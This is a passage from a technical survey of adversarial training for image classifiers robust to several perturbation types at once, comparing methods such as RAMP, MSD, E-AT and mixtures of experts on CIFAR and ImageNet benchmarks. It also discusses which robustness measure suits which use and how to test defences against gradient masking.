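$$\alpha_i=\alpha\,\frac{\bar L}{L_i}$$

where L̄ is the mean loss over the types. For losses of 1.0 and 0.6, the multipliers are 0.8 and 1.33. The harder type therefore gets 37.5% of the total weight, where min-max weighting with γ = 1 gives it 70%.

This rule has a simpler interpretation than the one from stability. The gradient of Lᵢ divided by Lᵢ is the gradient of log Lᵢ, so the update reduces the sum of the log losses, or equivalently their product. A 10% cut in the loss on any type then counts the same, however high that loss was. That seems sensible for average accuracy when training can't do much to reduce a hard type's high loss, because extra weight on that type would be wasted.

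The loss is less convincing as an estimate of smoothness. The derivation assumes that the best possible loss on every perturbation type is zero, yet networks still misclassify about half the CIFAR-10 test images under an ℓ∞ attack. A high loss on one type may mean only that its attack has a larger budget.

The experiments used a PreActResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, and perturbation budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The figures are percentages, and the last four columns are means over five runs.

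| Training | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, union | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 56.9 | 43.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| Smoothness weights | 59.2 | 46.1 | 35.4 | 25.3 |
| MSD | 57.5 | 47.0 | 34.0 | 26.2 |

Smoothness weighting has the best average accuracy on both datasets, and MSD has the best union accuracy, so each method does best on the measure it was designed for. Smoothness weighting also raised ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.9% to 46.6%, although ℓ∞ was the hardest type and probably received the least weight. The shift in proportions therefore can't fully explain the improvement, and the larger average step may also have helped.

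Some other figures in the same results can't be right. The network trained only on ℓ∞ has 17.2% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks but a union accuracy of 40.1%, which should be no higher than 17.2%. On CIFAR-100, the ℓ1-trained network does better under ℓ1 attack (73.4%) than on clean images (71.0%). These errors concern the single-type networks, not the comparison in the table, but they are a reason to replicate the results. A workshop version, *Improving Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations Through the Lens of Uniform Stability* (2023), claims competitive rather than state-of-the-art performance.

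### Training only on the extreme norms

Croce and Hein's extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) saves computation by leaving out ℓ2 attacks. It randomly chooses between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks during training, relying on their argument that robustness to both norms also gives robustness to the norms in between. The method can train a network from scratch or quickly fine-tune one that is already robust to a single norm. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) measured 78 seconds per epoch for E-AT with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 219 seconds for training on the worst of three attacks.

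How well E-AT works without ℓ2 examples depends on the budgets. With budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 12 in ℓ1, Jiang and Singh found that raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.75 to 1.0 barely changed E-AT's union accuracy (40.5% and 40.3%). At 1.5, ℓ2 became the hardest type and E-AT's union accuracy fell to 25.5%, while worst-type training, which uses ℓ2 examples, reached 35.6%. This fits the earlier linear argument, which guarantees protection only up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.61.

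### Changing the loss so that the types conflict less

When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust network on ℓ1 examples, it lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch, and E-AT had the same problem. Reweighting the perturbation types only changes which type loses robustness, so their method, RAMP, adds terms meant to reduce how much is lost.

RAMP first chooses the two types that conflict most. A practitioner trains one network on each type, measures its robustness to that same type, and keeps the two types with the lowest results. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. For every image, training then computes both attacks, and the loss is

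$$L_{\max}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty(x)\,\|\,p_1(x)\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the stronger of the two attacks. In the second term, p∞ and p₁ are the network's output probabilities under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and C contains the images the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. This term pulls the two outputs together, so that learning to resist ℓ1 doesn't undo correct answers under ℓ∞. It excludes images outside C because matching a wrong answer wouldn't help.

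A second component protects clean accuracy. Each epoch runs twice from the same parameters, once on clean images and once on adversarial ones. For each layer, RAMP compares the directions of the two updates using their cosine similarity. If the cosine is positive, RAMP scales the clean update by it and averages the result with the adversarial update. If the cosine is zero or negative, RAMP discards the clean update for that layer. The additional clean epoch takes 6 seconds and the comparison takes 0.04 seconds. In total, RAMP takes 157 seconds per epoch, twice as long as E-AT.

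The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for networks trained from scratch, averaged over five runs and tested with AutoAttack at budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. Jiang and Singh took the figures for the other methods from Croce and Hein, and I calculated the average over the three types.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
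| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 42.4 |
| Worst type for each image | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 53.5 | 44.0 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 53.4 | 44.6 |

RAMP's union accuracy is up to 4.5 points higher than that of equal weighting, but its average accuracy is slightly lower. It gains about 5 points against ℓ∞ and loses about 4 against ℓ1. E-AT would be the better choice here against an attacker who picks a perturbation type at random, and it takes half as long.

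Worst-type training achieves most of RAMP's gain over equal weights. At λ = 5, RAMP's remaining lead of 0.6 points is no larger than the standard deviation across runs. At λ = 2, RAMP has no lead, but its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. When training from scratch, RAMP's main advantages over worst-type training are therefore its lower computing time and better clean accuracy.

RAMP helps large pretrained networks more. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a WideResNet-28-10 that was already robust to ℓ∞ perturbations and had been trained with additional images. It reached a union accuracy of 52.7% with RAMP and 47.9% with E-AT. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255, a small vision transformer fine-tuned for one epoch reached 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower with RAMP. Neither comparison includes training with equal weights.

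### Giving each attack its own expert

A network could also keep separate parameters for different attacks. In a mixture of experts, some layers have several sets of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one for each input. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) builds the experts from a curve between two trained networks.

They first train one network against ℓ1 attacks, with parameters θ₁, and another against ℓ∞ attacks, with parameters θ₂. A third set of parameters, ω, bends the path between them:

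$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Every value of t gives a complete network. At t = ½, for example, the parameters are a quarter θ₁, half ω and a quarter θ₂. Training samples values of t at random and adjusts ω so that networks all along the curve resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Networks do better against ℓ1 attacks near one end of the curve and against ℓ∞ attacks near the other, while ℓ2 robustness peaks in between.

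Zhang and Wang select four specialists from this curve, one each for clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ inputs. They copy the specialists' parameters into experts in the three layers that matter most for robustness, and all inputs share the remaining layers. A final stage trains only the experts and routers, with a weight of 0.4 on the clean loss and 0.6 on the worst-case adversarial loss.

The method needs a long training schedule. On CIFAR-100, the two starting networks took 150 epochs each, then the curve took 50 and the experts took another 50. Updating only the 30% of curve parameters with the largest initial gradients cut the time for the curve stage by 36%, with little loss of accuracy.

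With the usual budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, a WideResNet-28-10 reached a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD and 15.9% for ERMC, an earlier method that uses a single network from such a curve. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD and 37.5% for ERMC. Zhang and Wang did not test equal weights.

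The router gives an attacker a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that pushes the router towards the ℓ1 expert and fools that expert at the same time. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 19.7% under the standard ℓ∞ attack but 14.6% under this one. If the new attack kept to the same ℓ∞ budget, union accuracy can't be higher than 14.6%, which is below the figures for both MSD and ERMC, which have no router to attack. On ImageNet-100, the same attack reduced accuracy to 38.2%, so the network's lead over ERMC shrinks from 2.1 points to at most 0.7.

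Using experts that were more specialised made the problem worse. When selecting experts, Zhang and Wang normally accept only networks whose worst-type accuracy is within 2 points of the best on the curve. Relaxing this limit to 10 points raised standard ℓ∞ accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 42.0% to 47.5%, but lowered accuracy under the new attack to 15.7%.

### Why the best union accuracies aren't comparable

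The highest union accuracies reported for these methods are 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, both from RAMP in 2024. The CIFAR-10 result needed a very large network and extra pretraining images. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, the highest is 19.5%, from Robust CurveMoE with experts in five layers instead of three, but the attack on the router casts doubt on that figure.

The budgets alone can change these figures more than any choice of method. Jiang and Singh trained the same network with RAMP at five ℓ∞ budgets, keeping the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets at 0.5 and 12:

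| ℓ∞ budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union accuracy | 59.1% | 57.4% | 44.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The ImageNet results have the same problem. RAMP was tested with an ℓ1 budget of 255 on 1,000 classes, while Robust CurveMoE was tested with an ℓ1 budget of 75 on 100 classes, so Robust CurveMoE's higher union accuracy doesn't show that it is the better method.

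Results from different papers may not be comparable even when the budgets are similar. On CIFAR-100, MSD has a union accuracy of 26.2% in Xiao and colleagues' experiments but 15.2% in Zhang and Wang's, even though Zhang and Wang used a larger network. Xiao and colleagues used 100-step attacks, Zhang and Wang used AutoAttack, and the training schedules also differed. "Union" can also mean different things, since the figure given under that name for Generalist++, a 2025 method, is an average of two accuracies.

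Each method's gain over equal weights in its own experiment is more informative than its accuracy alone. On CIFAR-10, smoothness weighting had a union accuracy of 46.1%, against 43.3% for equal weights, a gain of 2.8 points. RAMP trained from scratch had 44.6%, against 40.1% for equal weights, so it gained more (4.5 points) even though its accuracy was lower.

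## Does aiming for the worst case change the best choice?

Aiming for the worst case changes the best choice most when choosing between training on random perturbations and training on adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, one method that does very well against random perturbations classifies less than 1% of images correctly against PGD. The aim matters less when choosing among methods that train on several attacks. Methods built for the average and methods built for the worst case often differ by only a point or two, and sometimes one method is best on both.

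### Three meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" can mean the worst perturbation within a type, which PGD searches for. It can also mean the worst type overall, measured by worst-type accuracy, or the worst type for each input, measured by union accuracy.

Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 5 to 8. The classifier's average accuracy and worst-type accuracy are both 60%, but its union accuracy is 20% because only images 9 and 10 withstand both attacks. On a second classifier, both attacks succeed on the same five images, so all three figures are 50%. The first classifier is therefore better by average or worst-type accuracy but worse by union accuracy.

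Each measure fits a different assumption about the inputs. Let qᵢ be the share of inputs with perturbation type i. If the shares are known, expected accuracy is the average weighted by them. If they could take any value, the lowest possible expected accuracy is the worst-type accuracy:

$$\min_{q}\sum_i q_i\,\mathrm{Rob}_i=\min_i\mathrm{Rob}_i$$

This assumes that the perturbation type doesn't depend on the image. The first classifier gets 60% right however often A and B occur, as long as they are assigned to images at random. An attacker who uses A on images 1 to 4 and B on images 5 to 8 lowers its accuracy to 20%.

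### When the mean and the minimum disagree

In Liu and colleagues' single-generator experiment, ranking by worst-case accuracy gives a slightly different order from ranking by average accuracy. The table gives the mean and minimum of PreActResNet18's accuracies on clean, corrupted and adversarial test images, in percent.

| Training images | Mean | Minimum | Test images with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
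| Clean | 66.6 | 37.2 | adversarial |
| PGD, 8/255 | 65.2 | 44.1 | corrupted |
| Gaussian noise | 76.0 | 64.3 | adversarial |

Training on clean images gives a mean 1.4 points higher than training on PGD images, but a minimum 6.9 points lower. Training on images with Gaussian noise beats both on either measure, so it is the best of the three options whether the goal is the mean or the worst case.

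The reversal also depends on the network. On WideResNet, PGD images score higher than clean ones on both the mean (76.0% against 66.1%) and the minimum (59.9% against 38.0%). The measure does matter there when comparing Gaussian noise with PGD. They are nearly level on the mean (76.1% and 76.0%), but Gaussian noise is 5 points ahead on the minimum.

### The "max" strategy

A training method can aim at the union directly. For each training image, the "max" strategy of Tramèr and Boneh works as follows:

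1. Run a complete attack of every type against the current parameters.
2. Compute the loss on each of the resulting images.
3. Train on the image with the highest loss and discard the others.

The "avg" strategy trains on all of them instead. Min-max weighting turns into the "max" strategy when its penalty γ is zero.

If every attack found the maximum loss within its budget, step 3 would always pick the worst perturbation in the union. Real attacks fall short by different amounts, which can change which perturbation the "max" strategy picks. For example, suppose the highest possible losses on an image are 1.5 for ℓ1 and 1.0 for ℓ∞, but the ℓ1 attack only finds a loss of 0.6. The "max" strategy then trains on the ℓ∞ image and gives no weight to ℓ1, the more dangerous type, while the "avg" strategy would still give ℓ1 half the weight.

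### Multi steepest descent

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, merges the separate attacks into one. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), compares the types at every step of the attack instead of once at the end:

1. Start with no perturbation, δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current δ.
3. For each norm, take the step that would raise the loss fastest for its size, then move the result back inside that norm's budget.
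4. Compute the loss at each candidate, keep the highest, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with v_p as the step for norm p and Π_p as the projection onto its budget,

$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big),\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}}L(\theta,x+\delta_p^{t+1},y)$$

An ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, and an ℓ2 step moves in the direction of the gradient. The standard ℓ1 attack is slow because it changes one pixel per step, so MSD changes several at once.

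The two-feature classifier from the first section shows the switching. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂. The input (0.5, 0.6) has a score of 0.4 and a label of +1, so a lower score means a higher loss. The budgets are 0.2 in ℓ∞ and 0.4 in ℓ1, with steps of 0.1 in both norms.

| Step | Score after an ℓ∞ step | Score after an ℓ1 step | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | ℓ∞ |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.10 | ℓ∞ |
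| 3 | −0.20 | −0.25 | ℓ1 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.30 | ℓ1 |

After two steps the attack has used up the ℓ∞ budget, and it continues with ℓ1 steps. Two more ℓ1 steps bring it to (0.1, 0.6), where the score is −0.4, the lowest that either budget allows. The "max" strategy would find the same point, because a linear classifier's gradient never changes direction. In a deep network the two methods can reach different points, though MSD's final perturbation always lies within at least one of the budgets.

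MSD also takes less computation than the "max" strategy. At each step, MSD computes one gradient for all the norms and adds only one evaluation of the loss per norm, while the "max" strategy computes a separate gradient for every type of perturbation.

### How much does the strategy matter?

Tramèr and Boneh trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with both of their strategies. Accuracies are in percent.

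| Perturbation types | Strategy | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | "avg" | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | "max" | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | "avg" | 73.0 | 65.2 |
| ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | "max" | 72.4 | 65.7 |

For ℓ∞ and ℓ1, "max" scores higher than "avg" on both the worst-case and average measures, even though "avg" was designed for the average. For ℓ∞ and rotations, each strategy scores higher on the measure it was designed for, by about half a point.

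These gaps are too small to be conclusive. Tramèr and Boneh tested on 1,000 images, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison a little more precise. If the networks disagree on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so a lead of 1.7 points could still be due to chance. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty.

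There's also a reason to expect similar results. For losses that can't be negative,

$$\max_i L_i\;\le\;\sum_i L_i\;\le\; n\max_i L_i$$

so driving either the sum or the maximum to zero drives the other to zero too. Tramèr and Boneh report that both strategies reached 100% accuracy on the training data. Once a network fits every training image under every attack, the two objectives have little left to disagree about. What remains is poor generalisation to new images. Separate networks for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 reach 71.0% and 66.2%, so a single network that matched both could have a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The best one falls 5 points short of that, about three times the gap between the strategies.

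The union figures are also close to the averages. With two perturbation types, the difference between average and union accuracy is half the share of images on which exactly one attack succeeds. For the "max" network trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the difference is 3 points, so exactly one attack succeeds on only about 6% of the images, and on the rest both succeed or both fail.

Maini and colleagues found larger differences with three perturbation types. They trained a PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The average and worst-type columns are calculated from their accuracies for each norm.

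| Training | Clean | Average | Worst type | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 41.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 45.5 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| "Max" | 81.0 | 48.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| "Avg" | 84.6 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 55.1 | 48.0 | 47.0 |

These methods rank in the same order on all three robust measures, so only choosing by clean accuracy would change the decision. MSD's 6.4-point lead over "avg" on the union is too large to come from sampling error alone, although most of the attacks ran on only 1,000 images.

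Surprisingly, "max" does worse than "avg" on the union, even though "max" is designed to optimize for it. On MNIST, "max" does better. Maini and colleagues conclude that both strategies can produce poor trade-offs that vary with the dataset.

A weak ℓ1 attack during training is a likely cause. Their network trained only on ℓ1 did reasonably well against the ℓ1 PGD attack it had trained on, but had 7.9% accuracy against the full set of ℓ1 attacks. They also had to give the ℓ1 attack more restarts to get good results from "max" on MNIST. Jiang and Singh's CIFAR-10 figures, from later networks, also fit this explanation. Training on the worst type for each image beat equal weights on the union and fell just short of them on the average.

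MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, it exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while "max" exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth of them and "avg" was even more sensitive. When MSD favoured one norm too much, changing the relative step sizes corrected it, which didn't work for "max" or "avg".

So the choice of measure can determine which of two well-tuned methods is better, but only when each does well on the measure it targets, as smoothness weighting and MSD did in the previous section.

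### Attackers who combine types

Even union accuracy only measures robustness to attackers who use one perturbation type per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the budget between types, for example using half the allowed rotation and half the ℓ∞ budget on the same image.

For two norms and a linear classifier with weights w, splitting the budget gains nothing. If a share β of the effort goes to ℓ∞ and the rest to ℓ1, the score falls by at most

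$$\beta\,\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1+(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_1\max_i|w_i|$$

which is a weighted average of the damage from the two separate attacks and so never exceeds the larger one. Networks trained with "max" on CIFAR-10 behaved much like this, with accuracy falling from 61.1% against the union to 58.0% against the combined attack.

The argument fails for rotations, because a rotation moves pixels instead of adding to their values. Against combinations of ℓ∞ perturbations and rotations, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A classifier with good union accuracy on these two types can therefore still be much less accurate when they are combined.

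### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Within a single type there is a whole range between a random perturbation and the worst one. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a scale that covers it:

$$\Big(\mathbb E_\delta\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here δ is a random draw from the allowed perturbations. With q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the highest loss. Suppose one harmful perturbation gives a loss of 2 and all the others give 0.1.

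| Chance of the harmful perturbation | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 10 | q → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.59 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 |

The worst case is the same in both rows, although one perturbation is 100,000 times rarer than the other. The rarer one barely affects the average. Rice and colleagues argue that people usually want something in between, because the worst case gives full weight to perturbations that practically never occur and the average can miss small regions that matter. The worst case isn't meaningful for Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit.

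Random sampling estimates the value poorly for large q because the sample rarely includes the high-loss perturbations that dominate the value. Rice and colleagues instead draw samples from a sequence of distributions that increasingly favour high losses, then take the geometric mean of the losses. This takes many gradient computations for each image, so the scale is more practical for testing a classifier than for training one.

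Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, replace q with a tolerance that is easier to interpret. With a tolerance τ of 1%, a classifier passes on an image if it gets at least 99% of random perturbations right. Training minimises the mean of the highest τ share of the losses, which is

$$\min_c\Big[c+\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E_\delta\max\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-c,\,0\big)\Big]$$

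With 20 random perturbations of an image and τ = 10%, for example, the procedure trains on the two with the highest losses. It does not require a search for a worst case.

Robey and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of images for which the classifier correctly labels at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Clean | Random perturbations | PGD attack | 99% measure |
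|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| PGD | 84.4 | 84.2 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

Their method beats PGD training by 6 points on the 99% measure and by more than 9 points on clean images, but it's no better than ordinary training against a PGD attack. In an image with 3,072 values, the perturbations that an attacker looks for can occupy far less than 1% of the allowed set, so a classifier can fail on all of them and still stay within a 1% tolerance.

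Their theory shows the same divide. For two Gaussian clouds of data in d dimensions, with an ℓ2 budget, the accuracy a classifier must give up for this kind of robustness shrinks towards zero like 1/√d at any tolerance above zero, but doesn't shrink at zero tolerance. The difference comes from the √d gap between random and worst-case perturbations described earlier. In high dimensions, a classifier can therefore resist nearly all perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy, but this provides little security.

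PGD training also improved the 99% measure, from 79.2% to 82.3%, though it lowered clean accuracy. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of 13 training methods for robustness to random perturbations, describes such improvements as a frequent by-product of adversarial training. In Robey and colleagues' results, training for robustness to random perturbations did not similarly improve adversarial robustness.

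### Measured gaps between average and worst norms

Two papers from 2026 measure how much a classifier's robustness varies across norms. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, where all ten are ranked by robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. According to the results section, the mean drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to accuracy against the worst norm is 23.5 points, and the gap between the average over norms and the worst norm is 11.2 points. The abstract instead gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness.

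Even the smaller figure is uncertain. Talluri uses worst-type accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the norms, and union accuracy could be lower. The tests used only one ℓ1 attack and two ℓ2 attacks, and stronger attacks could widen the gap. The models also come from a ranking of ℓ∞ robustness alone, so the gap is weak evidence about networks trained on a mixture. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy was 25 points above worst-type accuracy after ℓ∞ training but only 7 points above it after MSD training.

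*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares 30 defences over ranges of budgets instead of one budget for each norm. The ranking of the defences changes with the budget, and a defence can rank very differently from one norm to another. The norm used in training doesn't directly determine how broad the resulting robustness is. The changes in ranking are a problem for worst-type accuracy, because the budgets determine which type counts as the worst. If the ℓ∞ budget is large enough, ℓ∞ is the worst type for every method, and worst-type accuracy is the same as ℓ∞ accuracy.

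### Choosing a measure for a given use

The main argument for aiming for the worst case is that attackers choose a perturbation type deliberately rather than at random. An attacker who can try several altered images before sending one needs only one to succeed, so union accuracy is the correct measure for this situation.

The main objection is cost. Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained network loses 10 points on clean images, and those errors occur every day, whether or not anyone attacks. If a share a of inputs carries a PGD attack and the rest carry random perturbations, their own method and PGD training have equal expected accuracy when

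$$93.8\,(1-a)+0.7\,a=84.2\,(1-a)+47.1\,a,\qquad a\approx 0.17$$

When a is below 17%, the method with almost no protection against attacks gets more inputs right overall. But that calculation treats a as fixed. An attacker who learns that the attack works can attack more often, which raises a, and one successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes. The threshold is useful only where attacks are rare for reasons outside the attacker's control and errors do about the same harm whether or not they come from an attack.

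Natural variation is different because fog and camera noise aren't chosen to make a classifier fail. *PRBench* argues that robustness to random perturbations is more relevant to real use than robustness to the worst one. If the frequency of each type is known, the weighted average is the expected accuracy, and aiming for the minimum can waste effort on a rare, hard type. Raising accuracy by 10 points on a corruption that affects 1% of images adds 0.1 points overall, which a loss of 0.2 points on the other 99% would more than cancel.

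Some classifiers make sense only if the gois to maximize average accuracy. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black pixels at their edges, so a program could detect them and send them to a network trained on rotations, and send all other images to an ℓ∞-trained one. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would give the best possible average, which from their figures would be about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the "avg" strategy. *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to norms, training one specialist for each type and using the most confident output. To save storage, a small network generates each specialist's parameters, which cuts their number by about 80% for a ResNet-50.

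The rule for selecting a specialist is a weak point against someone who chooses the attack. If an ℓ1 perturbation makes the ℓ∞ specialist confidently wrong, the rule could select that specialist even when the ℓ1 specialist has the right answer. The router in Zhang and Wang's mixture of experts had the same kind of weakness.

Often the frequencies are known only roughly. A practitioner can then set a range and compare the lowest expected accuracy within it. Expected accuracy changes linearly with the adversarial share, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. The table does this for Liu and colleagues' PreActResNet18, with an adversarial share between 5% and 30% and the remaining images split equally between clean and corrupted.

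| Training images | 5% adversarial | 30% adversarial | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 82.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.9 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 59.6 |

Gaussian noise has the highest minimum here. If the adversarial share could be anything from 0% to 100%, Gaussian noise would still have the highest minimum (64.3%), but PGD (58.6%) would overtake salt-and-pepper noise (54.1%). Using a wide range can therefore favor a perturbation because it protects against a share of attacks that the practitioner has no reason to expect.

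## How can one test whether a mixture has worked?

High accuracy against the training attacks is weak evidence that a mixture has worked. One MNIST network trained on three norms had more than 70% accuracy under each attack it had trained on, but its union accuracy was only 52.4% once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients. A sound test therefore needs stronger and more varied attacks than training used, including at least one perturbation type absent from training. Comparing two mixtures also takes several training runs and thousands of test images, because good mixtures often differ by only a percentage point or two.

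### How a mixture can hide its errors

Tramèr and Boneh traced gradient masking on MNIST to the threshold filters described earlier, which ignore a pixel until its value x is high enough. In the network of Mądry and colleagues, one filter computes roughly

$$\max\big(0,\;1.34\,(x-0.3)\big)$$

An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, which raises the filter's output from 0 to 0.94 at each of them. But the filter's gradient is zero at every black pixel, so PGD can't use it to choose which four to change.

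Training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 together doesn't remove the thresholds. The table shows the MNIST accuracies, in percent, of the two networks Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms.

| Test attack | Uses gradients | "Avg" network | "Max" network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: PGD | yes | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| ℓ1: their own attack | yes | 66.3 | 72.1 |
| ℓ1: EAD | yes | 62.4 | 70.0 |
| ℓ1: Pointwise Attack | no | 68.6 | 69.6 |
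| All ℓ1 attacks | | 53.9 | 62.6 |
| ℓ2: PGD | yes | 77.7 | 75.7 |
| ℓ2: Carlini–Wagner | yes | 72.3 | 71.8 |
| ℓ2: Boundary Attack | no | 64.6 | 59.7 |
| All ℓ2 attacks | | 58.3 | 56.0 |
| Union of all types | | 49.9 | 52.4 |

No single attack brought the "avg" network's accuracy below 62.4%, but half of the images were misclassified under at least one attack. Different attacks succeed on different images, so a test with one attack per norm would have missed many errors.

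Comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't can reveal gradient masking. A gradient-free attack uses less information, so it should normally find fewer errors. On the MNIST network trained only on ℓ1, accuracy was 78.6% under Tramèr and Boneh's gradient-based ℓ1 attack and 91.6% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. On the ℓ∞-trained network, accuracy was 66.9% under the gradient-based attack but 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which is a clear sign of masking. Their "max" network for CIFAR-10 shows no such sign (63.1% and 83.4%).

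One can't detect gradient masking from the training loss, because masking can lower the loss more than real robustness does. The ℓ∞-trained network, which masks gradients, had higher accuracy under ℓ2 PGD (78.1%) than the network trained on ℓ2 PGD (74.7%). Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or using methods with provable guarantees, but both require a lot of computation.

### Which attacks should the test include?

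The test attacks should take more steps than the training attacks and start from several random points. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained with 10 steps of ℓ∞ PGD and tested with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Short attacks can even make the less robust model look better. In Xie and Yuille's tests, the models' ranking reversed when the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 2,000.

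AutoAttack is a good minimum test for each norm. It runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically and use different losses, Fast Adaptive Boundary, which searches for the nearest misclassified input, and the gradient-free Square Attack. Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's creators tested it on more than 50 published models, it lowered the robust accuracy of all but one, often by more than 10 points.

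A fixed set of attacks can still miss errors, so *RobustBench* (2020) accepts results from adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. It also warns that attacks may overfit to a few models that researchers test repeatedly. Talluri describes a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and a 2025 finding that TRADES masks gradients under some training settings.

The simplest way to combine the results is to record whether each attack succeeded on each image. The robust accuracy for each perturbation type and the union accuracy can both be computed from that record. Adding an attack can then only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, so a weak attack wastes computing time but does no other harm.

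### What newer attack ensembles add

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one budget. The attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, instead search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel each image, so a single run estimates accuracy at every budget. If the smallest perturbations for four images have sizes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1.

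A greedy search builds the ensembles. At each step, it gives more queries to whichever attack improves the estimate most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. On 13 networks not used in the search, an ensemble with 12,000 queries per image lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by an average of 1.5 points for ℓ2 and 0.6 for ℓ1. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points.

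The method also offers a cheap way to reject a weak candidate. Additional queries can only lower a network's measured accuracy. If a new network after 4,000 queries is already below the reference network after 12,000 at every budget, there's no need to spend the other 8,000. (This assumes that the reference's own figures are close to final.)

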